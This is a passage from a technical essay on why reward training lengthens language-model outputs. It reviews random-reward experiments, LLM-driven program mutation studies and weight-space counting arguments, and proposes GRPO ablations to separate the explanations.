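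An experiment by Mao and colleagues supports the idea that habits spread between prompts. They trained OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with random rewards on "problems" made of random tokens, then tested it on real arithmetic problems. When the training prompts shared the test prompts' instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole training prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

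### Language models as mutation operators

Some recent systems use a language model to mutate programs. Removing selection from such a system shows which programs the model produces by itself. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) repeatedly asked a model to change a short program for steering an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, good or bad, for 300 steps. To compare the programs' structures, they replaced details such as "turn left" with general labels such as "action".

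The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to run 150 of these chains, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random branch with a random new one, visited about 143. Many of the language model's chains settled into a short cycle, and some alternated between the same two programs.

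The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Over 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in its most repetitive chain, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225.

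These results count against the premise that the search samples possible programs without bias. Most of the chains kept returning to a few familiar programs, even though many others were available and nothing selected against them. However, Gurkan and colleagues did not measure whether programs became longer. Their experiment also doesn't allow a fair comparison of growth, because they limited the classical operator's trees to a depth of four to keep unlimited growth from inflating its count of different programs.

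Their counts still limit growth. Two programs with the same structure have the same number of nodes, so a chain with fewer than 20 structures has fewer than 20 different program sizes. Such a chain cannot grow steadily over 300 steps, though it could make a few large jumps. The chains that explored more could have grown much more.

Adding selection doesn't produce large growth either, at least in the best programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of systems that combine language-model mutations with selection. The best program typically grew to 1.33 times its original number of lines over 100 iterations on mathematical tasks. It stayed about the same size on competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large.

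These figures can't show whether program length drifts while the score stays the same. They follow the best program found so far, which changes only when the search finds a higher-scoring one, so every recorded increase in length came with a gain in score. The final program was also typically only four to six edits from the starting one, so length had little chance to drift. The average size of all the programs that tied for the best score would be a better measure.

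Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during these searches were exact copies of lines the model had deleted earlier. This repetition resembles the cycles in Gurkan and colleagues' chains. Unlike reward training, though, the search in both studies changed only programs and left the model's weights fixed.

### Counting models instead of outputs

Reward training searches over settings of the model's weights, and each setting defines a distribution of outputs for every prompt. The huge number of possible long outputs therefore doesn't imply that a huge number of settings make the model write at length.

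Suppose a model has only one adjustable weight, the end token's score, which is the same at every position. Average lengths between 100 and 200 tokens correspond to a range of scores about 0.70 wide, and average lengths between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens correspond to a range about 0.69 wide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^4,500 times as many texts of 1,000 tokens as of 100, but this doesn't affect the width of either range.

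In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its first stage of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical outputs with identical random rewards. When the outputs came from the later version, average accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points in that version and 2.9 in the earlier one. Since the outputs and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models' weights.

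A defender of the counting argument could therefore count weight settings instead of outputs. If most of the settings that earn a given reward produce long outputs, a search that moves randomly among them should end up producing longer outputs. This argument needs evidence that training tends to find the behaviour that occupies the most volume in weight space.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) trained small classifiers many times and recorded how often training led to each function, meaning each pattern of answers on a test set. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two were closely correlated, so training mostly found the functions that occupy the largest volume of weight space.

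Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that counting functions one by one gives badly wrong predictions. They were discussing whether training would produce deceptive models, but their point applies more generally. Among the functions that fit a set of training data, those that fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed. For instance, there are 10^1,000 ways to give 1,000 new images one of ten labels, and only one is entirely correct. Counting each function once would therefore suggest that neural networks almost never generalise, yet they often do.

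Critics replied that the mistake was to count every function equally. If we count weight settings instead, functions that generalise can occupy far more volume than those that don't. This is a good defence of counting in general, but it doesn't support the argument about length until someone measures the volumes. Mingard and colleagues also started from random weights. Reward training starts from a capable model and usually stays fairly close to it, so the relevant volume is that of nearby weight settings that preserve the reward.

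This volume might favour length because only one token ends the text, while all the others continue it. Suppose random changes to the weights shift every token's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the probability of continuing is spread over many tokens, their combined weight rises by about 13% (a factor of e^0.125), because the increases outweigh the decreases. The end token's score is equally likely to rise or fall. A model that averaged 500 tokens would then typically average about 566.

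This effect depends on the number of ways to continue. But when a language model is fairly certain of its next word, one token has most of the probability, and that token's score is also equally likely to rise or fall, so the typical effect on length is close to zero. Random-reward updates differ in pattern from independent noise, since they depend on the outputs the model samples.

We could measure the volume directly by making many copies of a trained model, each with small random changes to its weights, and comparing the output lengths of the copies that are equally accurate. No published study appears to have done this for length.

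### A test that could separate the explanations

A good test would begin by estimating q(L), the rewarded share at each length, separately for each prompt. Very short or long outputs may be too rare to sample normally, so we can force a length by blocking the end token until step L and then stopping the output there. Blocking the end token changes how likely each text is, so each forced output needs the weight

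w = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(L−1)) × h_L,

where h_t is the model's normal probability of stopping at step t. The estimate of q(L) is the sum of w × reward divided by the sum of w, and the average of w estimates how often the model writes an output of that length. If a forced output continues past a point where the model would normally stop with probability 0.95, its weight falls by a factor of 20. A few outputs may therefore dominate the estimate, and some lengths will need a lot of samples.

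The unweighted average reward of the forced outputs shows whether making the model write more improves its answers, whereas q(L) shows whether its naturally longer answers are better.

The covariance rule then predicts how length should change. Under the same idealised update, the success rate p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Dividing the rate of change in length by this rate gives

change in average length = (average length of correct outputs − average length of incorrect outputs) × change in success rate.

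The prediction doesn't depend on the learning rate, so we don't need to know how large each update is. For example, if correct outputs average 222 tokens and incorrect ones 178, raising the success rate from 27% to 50% should lengthen outputs by about 10 tokens. On a prompt that the model always solves, the success rate can't rise, so the predicted growth is zero. Any growth beyond the prediction needs another explanation.

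To find that explanation, we could compare ordinary GRPO with three other kinds of run:

- **Corrected loss.** This removes the division by length. If the excess growth disappears, the update rule was probably responsible.
- **Shuffled rewards.** Within each group, we randomly reassign the rewards among the outputs. This preserves the number of successes and the sizes of the advantages but breaks their link with length. Consistent growth here would count against the reward explanation.
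- **Entropy bonuses of several strengths.** A bonus on the entropy of whole outputs should make the number of outputs matter, so it shows what a real counting effect looks like. Comparing it with a bonus averaged over tokens would help to separate this effect from a general increase in uncertainty.

All the runs should use the same fixed set of prompts to measure length, because filtering the training prompts can change output length. In *NGRPO* (2025), outputs in two training runs were longer because those runs filtered out groups in which every answer was correct, leaving harder problems. On a fixed evaluation, outputs from one of the two methods, DAPO, became steadily shorter. The runs should also have a high maximum length and omit clipping and penalties for diverging from a reference model where training remains stable without them.

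Each condition needs several runs, because the effects of random rewards can differ greatly from run to run. In one set of eight runs by Mao and colleagues, accuracy started at 13.5%. It ended between 59% and 77.5% in four of the runs, which accounted for most of the average gain. Changing the group size provides a further check. With coin-flip rewards and plain gradient steps, the formula for C implies that drift caused by noise should initially be about 1.76 times as fast with groups of four as with groups of eight.

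The shuffled runs don't show whether growth on easy prompts comes from habits learned on hard ones, because they remove the useful habits as well. To test this, we could train one copy of the model on problems where correct outputs are longer than incorrect ones and another on problems where they are shorter, then measure output length in both copies on prompts that the starting model always solves. If habits spread, outputs on those prompts should get longer in the first copy and shorter in the second. If the number of long outputs drives the growth, they should get longer in both.

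The most direct test would change the number of long outputs and nothing else. We could train a small model that writes an answer and then either stops, with probability 0.5, or adds a meaningless filler token and chooses again. One version would have a single filler token, and another would have 1,000, all equally likely. The checker would ignore the filler. The second version has 1,000^k times as many correct outputs with k filler tokens, but both start with the same length distribution and the same q(L). With the ordinary reward, the covariance rule predicts the same average length in both, while the counting argument predicts more growth in the second.
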